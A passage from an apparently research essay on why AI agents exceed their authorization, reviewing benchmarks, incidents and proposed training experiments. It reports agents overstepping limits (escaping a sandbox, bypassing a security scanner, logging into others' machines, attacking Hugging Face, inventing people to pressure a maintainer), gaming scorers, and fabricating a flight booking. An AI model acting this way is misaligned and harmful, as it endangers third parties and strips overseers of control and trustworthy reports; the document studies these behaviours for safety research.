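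This is evidence against a general rise, at least in one family of models, but it is weaker evidence about search agents. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources, whereas search training rewards runs in which the model gathers information. The test also scores models' written responses to a scenario, which may differ from what they do with real tools.

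*SysAdmin* (2026) tested leading models in 2,800 runs and found that power-seeking was rare. It flagged 51 runs (1.8%) for behavior such as acquiring resources or increasing the model's autonomy, and a review confirmed 40 of them. This result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but a strong and indiscriminate habit of acquiring should have produced more cases.

### Training on search and testing on access

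No published study appears to have trained a model on search alone and then tested whether it takes files, credentials or permissions that nobody gave it. The acquisition account's central claim, that a habit learned in search carries over to this kind of taking, therefore has not been tested directly.

The closest study of search training tested how models handle harmful requests, not whether they learn a habit of acquiring. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. When given harmful requests, the trained models refused about as often as before, and they often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. But the Llama model still made harmful searches in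 57.1% of cases when it had access to the web.

But when Yang and colleagues used a short trigger to make models search before they could refuse, the search-trained models often made a series of harmful queries, while the original models were more likely to search for something safe. Query safety scores were up to 68.6% lower after search training in Qwen models and up to 69.6% lower in Llama models.

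Training on harmless questions can therefore weaken restraint in how a model searches. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is higher for queries that closely match the request, whatever the request is. That lesson is about what to search for, and it concerns the same tool the model used in training. The result doesn't show that the model values acquisition or would take a password.

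Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, found that outcome rewards on search questions led models to rely on a prohibited source of answers. However, the source was available during training and using it increased reward, so this was direct reinforcement, not transfer.

An agent might also extend a habit learned from permitted actions to prohibited ones without any change to its weights. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) tested an agent that kept a written library of skills and updated it after each task. In twelve practice tasks, the agent had permission to carry out a request it found in a file, and the user praised it for doing so. The test used 40 documents containing instructions the user had not authorized. The paper concludes that this kind of learning makes agents more vulnerable to such instructions.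 When the user instead praised the agent for reporting a request without acting on it, the agent carried out none of the instructions in the test. The agent learned to obey requests rather than to gather things, but it did apply what it learned from authorized actions to unauthorized ones.

### Permission and safety training

The difference in permission is a serious problem for the acquisition account. A search agent normally has permission to search, but grabbing access crosses a boundary, and a model that recognizes the boundary has a good reason to treat the two differently. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code rarely overreached when the request stated its limits. In the formula, a stated limit raises r, and a large enough r outweighs any habit.

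A habit would matter most where the boundary isn't marked, as with the finance folder in the sales example, because nothing there prompts the model to consider whether it has permission. It is a poorer explanation when an agent recognizes an explicit rule and then looks for a way around it.

Safety training might also block the spread. Anthropic's 2025 study found that more varied safety training reduced the misalignment that followed from cheating. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) identifies another protection, which applies to on-policy methods such as GRPO. In these methods, a model learns only from its own attempts, so reinforcement learning can't reward an action that safety training has made so unlikely that the model never tries it.

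Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on conversations with simulated users, half of whom gave good ratings to harmful or biased replies. Whether larger models exploited these users more or less depended on the task. Larger models exploited them less when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice about risky behavior (+0.81) or when answering political questions (+0.72). Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would exploit users.

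This protection would be weaker against a habit that begins with permitted searches. Reluctance to steal passwords can keep a model from trying theft during training, but it doesn't discourage ordinary web searches. The habit could therefore grow, and the reluctance would matter only once the agent came across a password. Yang and colleagues' Qwen models showed a comparable weakness when they searched before they had any chance to refuse.

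## Observations that tell the explanations apart

Nobody has published a decisive experiment, but existing runs provide some evidence. An agent that oversteps to finish its task should do so in different circumstances from one that oversteps out of a habit of acquiring information and access. Four questions about a run help distinguish the two.

### Four questions to ask of a run

| Question | Completion disposition | Acquisition habit | Separate causes |
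|---|---|---|---|
| Was the task already done, or doable by allowed means? | Little overstepping once the task is done, or while an allowed route is as easy as any other | Overstepping continues either way | Depends on when access paid off in training |
| Did the extra access serve the task? | Yes, or the agent had reason to expect that it would | Often not | Usually, because training reinforced access that helped |
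| Did acquiring cost the agent its success? | Only through misjudgment | Sometimes | Seldom, in situations that resemble training |
| Did obstruction raise the rate? | Yes, steeply | Little, apart from the effect of longer runs | Yes, if blocked tasks were common in training |

The predictions for separate causes are the vaguest because that explanation concerns whether searching and unauthorized access are linked, not why an agent takes unauthorized access. An agent could learn to take such access independently of searching and still take it only to finish its tasks. The four questions therefore mainly help decide between a completion disposition and an acquisition habit. Testing for separate causes requires checking whether agents that search more also overstep more.

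In the sales example, the agent already had the figure and had not been blocked, which favors an acquisition habit as the explanation. The other two answers don't help, because the ledger could have confirmed the $41 million and the agent still got full marks after opening it. Even the first two answers depend on what the agent had reason to believe at the time. If it distrusted the quarterly report, its task was not yet done.

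### When an allowed route was open

Zhang and colleagues designed AuthorizationBench, their October 2026 benchmark, so that an agent could always finish its task without overstepping. They began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and expanded these to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent. For tasks built directly from the cases, another model first took both the allowed route and the forbidden one to confirm that each worked. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal to overstep.

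The experiment covered four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Of the 6,864 runs across these 24 configurations, 1,315 (19.2%) included an overstep.

| Model | Tasks completed | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
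| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

Agents overstepped about equally often whether or not they completed the task:

| Result | Runs | Runs with an overstep | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 6,327 | 1,209 | 19.1% |
| Not completed | 537 | 106 | 19.7% |

The same counts show that agents completed the task in 91.9% of the runs in which they overstepped and 92.2% of the runs in which they did not. On average, then, overstepping did not go with a better chance of finishing. (It might still have helped if agents overstepped mostly on the harder tasks.)

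Like the results from Cao and colleagues, this counts against the strong version of the completion hypothesis, that agents overstep only when they have to. The agents completed the great majority of these tasks, so most of the allowed routes cannot have been hard to find, which weakens the defense that the agents overstepped because they had not found one. The weak version is easier to reconcile with these results, because a shortcut can save an agent effort without changing whether it finishes.

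The lack of correlation between completion and overstepping across the 24 configurations is weak evidence about drive. Twenty of the configurations completed between 92% and 97% of the tasks, so an agent with only a slight tendency to keep going would usually have finished too. The other four all used Gemini 3.8 Flash. A better measure of drive would be how long an agent keeps trying after its first approach fails.

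AuthorizationBench could show almost directly whether agents keep overstepping after they complete the task. The test software does not tell the agent that the task is complete or end the run when it is, so the agent decides when to stop, within limits of 35 steps and five minutes. An agent with a completion disposition should have little reason to overstep in the remaining steps, whereas one with an acquisition habit should overstep about as often as before. If agents with an unchanging acquisition habit took a fifth of their steps after completion, about a fifth of their oversteps should occur in those steps.

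Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,209 oversteps came after the agent had finished the task. Their appendices compare the timing of agents' questions to the user with the completion point and with the first overstep. In 66 runs, for example, the agent asked the user something only at or after completion. But they do not compare the timing of the oversteps with the completion point. It should be possible to do this from the transcripts, since the grading model had to locate the completion point to time the questions.

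Comparing the benchmark's 14 kinds of pressure could also help tell the explanations apart. In one kind, the allowed route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, which should tempt an agent that is overeager to finish. In another, an eye-catching item lies outside the task but next to material the agent needs, and the agent can finish without touching the item. An acquisitive agent should overstep more on these tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues give rates only for broader groups. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when an outsider had planted malicious instructions.

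That result at least shows that agents readily overstep even without an attacker. Whether overstepping would cause harm made little difference. In 91 other pairs, the rate of overstepping was 17.9% when it would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked a question, every question came after the first overstep. Acting first and asking afterward fits an agent in a hurry to finish, but it also fits an agent that saw no boundary.

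Two features of the scoring make an acquisition habit hard to detect. The benchmark counts only the actions on each task's list, so an agent that collected unrelated files would often get a clean record. Many of the listed actions, such as posting a reply on a forum from the user's account, also have nothing to do with gaining access.

### Whether the access served the task

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes cases that support overeager task completion as the explanation and cases that count against it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of an unreleased model because of unwanted behavior. It had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the same model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry.

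In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which tell participants to submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then submitted its work.

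The access clearly served the task as the benchmark described it, but it was unnecessary because the user had asked for something easier. A completion disposition explains this run well if "the task" includes every instruction the agent comes across. An acquisition habit is a poor explanation because the model broke out of the sandbox to hand over its results, not to collect anything.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner. It told the user what it was doing. These actions also served the task, though by cheating.

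Two later incidents fit overeager task completion less well. After adding safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and listed examples of what its new monitoring had missed. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, then logged in to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI writes that the model did this "without a good reason". In the other, the model needed a command-line tool and started a second coding agent to reach it, using a setting that switches off the usual permission checks, although it could have done the job without that setting.

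An acquisition habit would lead a model to explore other people's machines for no good reason. However, the exploring began when something went missing, and the model may have been looking for it or for a replacement. OpenAI's phrase means that it judged the logins unjustified, but they could still have had a purpose. The permission setting is also ambiguous. An agent might take more permission than a job requires because of an acquisition habit, or as a shortcut to avoid interruptions. Both incidents are single examples that OpenAI rated as low in severity.

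The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's account as an early sign of a model pursuing instrumental goals. He thinks the model gets around restrictions because doing so helps it complete its assigned task, and that its goals override its instructions. OpenAI reports that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training to improve this kept the model within bounds for longer. Mowshowitz accepts that this training may have helped but doubts that forgetting was the real problem. The scanner case supports his doubt, because the model openly described how it was evading the control and so had not forgotten it.

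Mowshowitz also points out that the known escapes mostly came to light because the model announced a finished task, as when it submitted its work in public. A model that left its sandbox for some other reason might have no cause to tell anyone. The published incidents may therefore overrepresent agents finishing tasks relative to agents quietly collecting things, which weakens the case for a disposition to complete tasks.

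Agents' written reasoning can also help show why they sought access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote for themselves.

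OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI system labeled the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

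| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

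The AI system also assigned each agent a main reason. For about 60% of the agents it was understanding the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or transcripts. Most of the agents therefore treated access as a means to a passing score. This is closer to the broad disposition in Shen's experiments, to score as highly as possible, than to a wish to do what the user asked.

Two-thirds of the agents showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. This could be a sign of an acquisition habit, but it could equally be practical, since both might help with cheating later. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, only a general hope of finding something interesting to share. An agent that gathers first and looks for a use afterward is hard to tell apart from one that gathers out of habit.

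The behavior of one coordinating agent is more informative. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it asked other agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. As in an outcome devaluation test, the agent stopped pursuing access that had lost its use, whereas a habit should have persisted for longer.

These labels deserve limited trust, partly because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of their analysis, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That could make opportunistic collecting look more purposeful than it was.

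An agent's stated reasons can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. If an agent's written reasoning can be unreliable about where it is, it can also be unreliable about why it takes something.

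### When gathering cost the agent its success

An agent that keeps gathering information until it fails is the clearest counterexample to the idea that agents search too much because they are eager to finish. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort came close to this in AuthorizationBench. It reached the 35-step limit in 22% of all its runs and 43% of its runs in the OpenHands harness, usually without finishing the task. Zhang and colleagues found that it often kept exploring its surroundings instead of completing the work.

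One of their examples closely resembles the sales run. A user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was somewhere in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the computer's running programs and system settings, searched folders outside its workspace, and read a private finance file in one of them. It continued until it ran out of steps.

This agent failed because it used up its steps gathering information, as an acquisition habit would predict, and it could not use the finance file once those steps were gone. But an agent that is trying hard to finish and searches poorly could fail the same way. If this agent had not yet found the figure, each new folder was another place to look, and its mistake was to look in the wrong places for too long. Checking whether agents like this one had already seen the figure when they left the workspace would separate the two explanations. If they kept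 searching after seeing it, their behavior would be much harder to explain as an effort to finish.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents deliberately gave up their own chances of success. The agents on the message board were trying to find a general way to deceive the scorer, and some of their experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers, often those with little time left. Several volunteers ended or broke their own runs while giving the others information.

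Neither explanation easily predicts that an agent would volunteer to give up its own run. An agent disposed to finish its own task should not sacrifice it, and neither should an agent with an acquisition habit if it will never receive the information gained. Some volunteers noted in their reasoning that they would be gone before the results arrived. The volunteers wrote about helping their peers or honoring an assignment. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. This might explain the behavior, but Wijk and colleagues did not look into it.

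But the sacrifice was often smaller than it appears, because many volunteers had already concluded that they could not pass. One with plenty of time left hesitated, reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", and agreed. By contrast, the agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it estimated that the risk to its task was too large for the small benefit. Agents that still had a chance of passing may have protected it, as a completion disposition predicts, but a few examples cannot show how common this was.

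The completion explanation could be stretched to cover the volunteers by saying they were disposed to see tasks finished, including other agents' tasks. That would be a different hypothesis, which would predict that an agent working alone takes fewer risks than one that can pass its discoveries on, and that explicit cooperation between agents increases overreach even when no task is blocked.

### When something stood in the way

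Obstruction is the best-supported of the four tests, mainly because of the Cornell experiments, in which matched runs with and without an error had very different rates of unsafe behavior. The 2026 incidents are consistent with those results but give a less reliable estimate of the effect.

OpenAI's long-running model differed from earlier models mainly in what it did when blocked. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a limit in the sandbox. On the training benchmark, they gave up on the public submission, while the new model kept trying until it succeeded. OpenAI had built the new model for long, independent work, so its greater overreach fits the idea that strengthening a tendency to finish also strengthens a tendency to overstep. But the new model was also more capable, and OpenAI did not separate the effects of persistence and capability. A less capable model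 might have been just as inclined to escape the sandbox but stopped because it couldn't find a weakness.

In ExploitGym, an agent had to attack a program through one particular flaw, which was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Their search led them to the shared systems where they found one another. One agent admitted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

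The obstruction was partly imaginary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out the answers that the test required, but their reasoning makes clear that they still regarded themselves as blocked. They thought that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting what it had. Anyone who considered only the actual scoring, and not what the agents believed about it, would conclude that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face after their task was effectively finished, and would count this as strong evidence for an acquisition habit.

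The number of agents involved also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack joined in, most of them soon after they saw what the others were doing. Because the agents read one another's messages, 700 agents can't be counted as 700 independent observations. Measuring the effect of obstruction would require comparing agents on impossible tasks with agents on solvable ones before either group had found the board.

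The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* comes closer to such a comparison. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

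Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the difference between the models is less certain than it looks from the counts.

AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its assigned task. In a number of runs, mistakes in the prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive methods. But in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed, so a closed route was evidently not necessary. The challenge was still hard, and an agent that has failed many times may treat a difficult route as a closed one. Comparing the rate of overstepping in runs with the faulty prompt to the rate in the other runs would show how much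 the fault contributed.

AISI also notes that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, although agents often explore such surroundings to learn what they can reach. Agents in the habit of acquiring whatever they could might have tried, since the institute's systems were the closest targets. The agents instead put a lot of effort into distant targets that they thought could help with the challenge, which modestly favors overeager task completion as the explanation. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario.

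### Exploring and overstepping in the same agents

The evidence on obstruction may not rule out any of the three explanations, because training on blocked tasks could produce the same pattern without any link to searching. If a single tendency drives both excess searching and unauthorized access, agents that search more should also exceed their authorization more often.

Results from Gemini 3.8 Flash are a rough test of the explanations. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high reduced the share of tasks it completed from 90% to 76%, apparently because it often kept exploring until it ran out of steps. Its overstepping rate barely changed, from 19.7% to 19.6%. In OpenHands, where it hit the step limit most often, it overstepped slightly less at high effort (16.8%) than at low effort (19.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

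Separate causes would predict a model that explores much more without overstepping more, which is hard to explain with a common cause. This conclusion is weakened by the benchmark's scoring, which would miss much of an agent's searching through unrelated folders. Reasoning effort may also change several things at once, including how carefully a model considers its instructions.

Ordinary office work would be a better setting in which to look for a link. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The tests used 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund, with no attacker. Each institute built its own version of the tests and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in total. Separate criteria covered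 whether the agent did the job correctly and whether it handled data safely. The table shows each institute's results on the six tasks it designed.

| Model | Singapore, fully correct | Singapore, fully safe | Korea, fully correct | Korea, fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 51.7% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 52.9% |
| C | 50.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Baek and colleagues observe that agents tended to gather too much information, or pass it to the wrong people, even while doing what the user had asked. Since an agent could complete most of these tasks in the normal way, this is more evidence that agents can take too much even when nothing blocks them. Agents could also do the job well without the excess. In Singapore's version of its own tasks, Model B was correct more often than any other model and was never unsafe.

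The most dramatic result comes from one of Singapore's tasks, in which a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it must not reveal. In all ten runs, two models met every correctness criterion but failed at least one safety criterion. This task tests whether agents disclose information under pressure from a customer, so it is weak evidence about why agents acquire things.

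When agents in these tests were blocked, they sometimes made up results instead of seeking unauthorized access. One agent couldn't open a flight-booking site, decided that it was in a test environment, and made up the reservation so that it could add the flights to a calendar. A tendency to finish the task, or appear to, explains this better than a habit of acquiring access or resources, since an invented booking gives the agent neither.

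The two institutes collected almost all the data needed to test whether the two behaviors have separate causes. Their five risk categories include retrieving more information than the task requires, which resembles over-searching, and using tools or records outside the task's boundary, which resembles access-grabbing. Separate scores for each category would show whether the models that retrieved too much were also the ones that crossed boundaries on tasks where nothing had gone wrong, but Baek and colleagues report a single safety score that combines all five. Even a full breakdown would cover only three models, too few to establish a correlation, though the method would work with more models.

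## Training experiments that would decide the question

Tests of finished models can show when an agent oversteps, but not which part of its training is responsible. When an agent learns to search under a reward based on outcomes, it practices finishing tasks and gathering information in the same runs, and the reward reinforces both. If training produces both a disposition to finish tasks and a habit of gathering information, they will have developed together by the time anyone tests the agent.

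Let D be the strength of the disposition and h the strength of the habit, and suppose that

rate of unauthorized access = (b × D) + (k × h)

If training raises D and h by two units each and the rate rises by 12 percentage points, then b + k = 6. The rise could come entirely from the disposition (b = 6, k = 0), entirely from the habit (b = 0, k = 6), or from any mix of the two. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to train models in which only one of D and h rises. Testing more agents with similar training wouldn't help, because D and h rise together in all of them.

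### Four copies of one model

The most direct experiment would start from one released model and compare four copies of it:

- The untrained copy gets no further training.
- The math copy learns to solve math problems under an outcome reward, without a search tool.
- The imitation copy learns to reproduce example runs full of needless searches, with no reward for right answers.
- The search copy learns to answer questions with a search engine under an outcome reward.

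None of the four copies has a chance to gain unauthorized access during training. All of them then take the same access tests. Cao and colleagues' tasks would suit this purpose because each has a workable authorized path and a tempting shortcut. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark would also work.

If a completion disposition causes both behaviors, the math copy should gain unauthorized access more often than the untrained copy, because outcome rewards strengthen the disposition on any task. The imitation copy should change little. If an acquisition habit transfers from searching to access, the imitation copy should change a lot and the math copy hardly at all. If the behaviors have separate causes, there should be almost no change in any copy, since training can only reinforce access that a model has tried. The table illustrates the three patterns with invented rates of unauthorized access.

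| Copy | Common cause | Transfer | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Math | 18% | 7% | 6% |
| Imitation | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| Search | 19% | 19% | 6% |

The search copy most resembles the agents in existing studies, but its expected rate is 19% under both the common-cause and transfer explanations. Only the math and imitation copies can distinguish between them.

The results might be less clear-cut. If the math and imitation copies both rose to about 12%, both mechanisms would probably be contributing. If only the search copy rose, a habit of acquiring might form only when gathering is rewarded, and imitation doesn't reproduce that reward.

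The tests should also include a search tool and count needless searches. If overeager task completion is the common cause, the math copy will search too much even though it never searched in training. Neither of the other explanations predicts this, and checking it requires no restricted files.

### Keeping access out of the training

A single overlooked opportunity to break the rules could ruin the experiment. When Li and colleagues left a forbidden source of answers accessible during search training, three small models went from using it on less than 1% of questions to at least 99.7%.

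The four-copy experiment needs training tasks on which breaking a limit never earns more reward, because making such opportunities rare isn't enough. Shen varied the share of training tasks that offered them. After equal amounts of training, models broke the limit for gain in 18.8% of test runs on the outside-service task when the share was 25%, and in 81.3% when it was 100%. With further training, the rate at the 25% share also rose to nearly 100%.

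The search engine should therefore return only public pages, and the grader should run on a computer that the model cannot reach. Math problems are safer than programming, where a model may be able to edit the tests that score it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Its rate of cheating on a separate set of coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

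The same study shows why the math copy is worth training. In one version of the model, lying on an honesty test rose both after training on the hackable tasks and after ordinary bug-fixing training, on tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. The reward for cheating may therefore not have caused the rise, though it would have seemed the obvious cause without the bug-fixing comparison.

### Building the imitation copy

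The imitation copy is the hardest to get right, because a model can copy more than the searches. If the example runs come from an agent trained on outcomes, they will also show it rewording failed queries, trying other sources and continuing after failures. A model that imitates those runs may learn persistence along with searching, and a rate of 18% would then fit a disposition to complete tasks just as well as a habit of searching.

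One remedy is to make the examples artificially. The researchers could collect questions that the untrained copy already answers from memory, record its answers, and insert several successful searches before each answer. The examples would then contain no failures or retries. To check that the imitation copy has not become more persistent than the untrained one, they could compare how long each keeps trying after a first failure on unrelated puzzles.

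The examples must also contain enough needless searching. In Tang and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained by imitation searched on 52.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, while Search-R1, which was trained on outcomes, did so on 82.8%. Ordinary imitation would therefore test the habit less strongly than outcome training does. Their imitation model also learned from runs chosen by rejection sampling, which normally keeps only runs with right answers and so lets outcomes influence training. The researchers should instead choose examples by how much searching they contain, and adjust the number of examples until the imitation and search copies over-search equally.

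It would also help to train a fifth copy, for the same number of steps, to imitate the untrained copy's own answers with no searches inserted. If its rate of unauthorized access rose too, the cause would be imitation training in general.

### Parts that researchers have already run

No published study appears to have compared all four copies, but several have trained one or two of them.

The closest match to the math copy comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition math, rewarding only correct answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and to 8% afterward. The other models changed in the same direction.

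A growing disposition to finish tasks would produce this result in a model with nothing to search and nothing to acquire. But the result is only weak support for a common cause. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" was never rewarded, and the models may simply have learned to stop saying it. Shi and colleagues also did not measure searching or unauthorized access.

Evidence on the search copy is plentiful but incomplete. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem during training with automatically checkable rewards, so the search copy should over-search as planned. Yang and colleagues' search models became less cautious about harmful searches, but none of the 16 configurations was trained on outcomes without search, so any outcome training might have had the same effect.

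Some evidence also suggests that search behavior carries over to new situations. A survey, *From Search to Decision* (2026), concludes that what models learn about seeking information can remain effective when the tasks, the underlying model or the search budget changes. But switching from one search task to another is a much smaller change than switching from searching web pages to searching for passwords.

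### How many test runs, and how many trainings

The experiment has to distinguish a rate of 18% from one of 7%. A standard formula gives the number of test runs each copy needs:

runs per copy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.18 × 0.82) + (0.07 × 0.93)] ÷ (0.18 − 0.07)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). The terms in square brackets measure how much the two rates would vary by chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.2127 ÷ 0.0121, or 138, and a slightly more exact version of the formula gives 141, so about 140 runs per copy would be enough.

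These should be 140 different tasks, because repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way and so provide less information. Distinguishing 7% from 6% would take about 9,500 runs per copy, so the experiment could not rule out a very small effect.

Testing a model more times can't correct for luck in its training. Training starts from a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the questions and the model's random choices, so two trainings that differ only in their seed produce different models. Cao and colleagues found that each model's rate of overstepping was stable across repeated tests of the finished model, with a standard deviation below two percentage points. This doesn't show how much the rate would differ between two trainings.

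Suppose seeds alone make a copy's rate vary with a standard deviation of five points (another invented figure). With one training per copy and 140 test runs, the difference between the math and imitation copies has a standard error of about 8 points, so a gap of 11 could easily be chance. Unlimited testing would only reduce the standard error to 7. With five trainings per copy and 140 runs per training, the standard error falls to about 3.6, about a third of the gap.

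Khursheed and colleagues repeated their final stage of training several times and found that cheating rates differed no more between two versions of their model than between repeats of the same version. If they had trained each version only once, they might have reported a difference that wasn't there.

Repeating the training with different random seeds would also show whether excess searching and unauthorized access are correlated among search copies that were otherwise trained identically. If the two behaviors have separate causes, we would not expect them to be correlated. Detecting a correlation of 0.63, the value in the earlier example with eight agents, would take about 18 seeds.

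These experiments are feasible with small models. Shi and colleagues trained a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters for 200 steps in about 150 hours on a single A100, a data-center chip. At that rate, ten outcome-trained models, five for math and five for search, would take roughly 1,500 hours, and running a search engine would add to that.

### Training away the excess searching

Another approach is to take an agent that already shows both behaviors, remove the excess searching, and measure whether its unauthorized access changes. The researchers would continue training three versions of the search copy for the same number of steps. The first would keep the plain outcome reward. The second would add Tang and colleagues' boundary-aware penalty, which applies only to searches the model doesn't need, and the third would add a penalty for long answers.

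The search penalty is ready to use. It removed roughly half or more of the searches with little loss of accuracy, but Tang and colleagues did not test its effect on unauthorized access.

If an acquisition habit causes unauthorized access, weakening the habit should reduce such access. In the earlier example of a useless password, halving the habit's strength lowers the pull from 0.1 to −0.1, so the agent leaves the password alone.

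If the two behaviors share a common cause, unauthorized access should not fall, and it might rise if the agent opens a restricted file to avoid several searches. If they have separate causes, the rate of access should not change. A fall would therefore favor transfer and a rise would favor a common cause, but an unchanged rate would be consistent with either a common cause or separate causes.

Showing that the rate did not change is also hard. With 140 runs per version and a true rate of 19% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so a substantial fall could go unnoticed. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 1,300 runs per version and several seeds.

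The penalty for long answers serves as a control, because a model penalized for searching may learn to do less in general. It might write less, take fewer steps and make fewer access attempts of every kind, so unauthorized access would fall even if no acquisition habit were involved. If unauthorized access falls equally under both penalties, this general reduction is the likely reason. If it falls only under the search penalty, transfer from searching to access is more plausible.

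*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trains models to try ordinary tools before riskier ones that have more privileges, with the heaviest penalty for trying a risky tool first. The reward also includes a small penalty for long responses. This design makes sense for building a safer agent, but a drop in the use of risky tools could come partly from the model doing less.

Counting useful actions is a further check on whether a model commits fewer violations only because it does less. In the command-line tests in *RLVP*, the model penalized for violations took about 13 productive actions per run, compared with about 4 for the model trained only on outcomes, so passivity doesn't explain its reduced violations.

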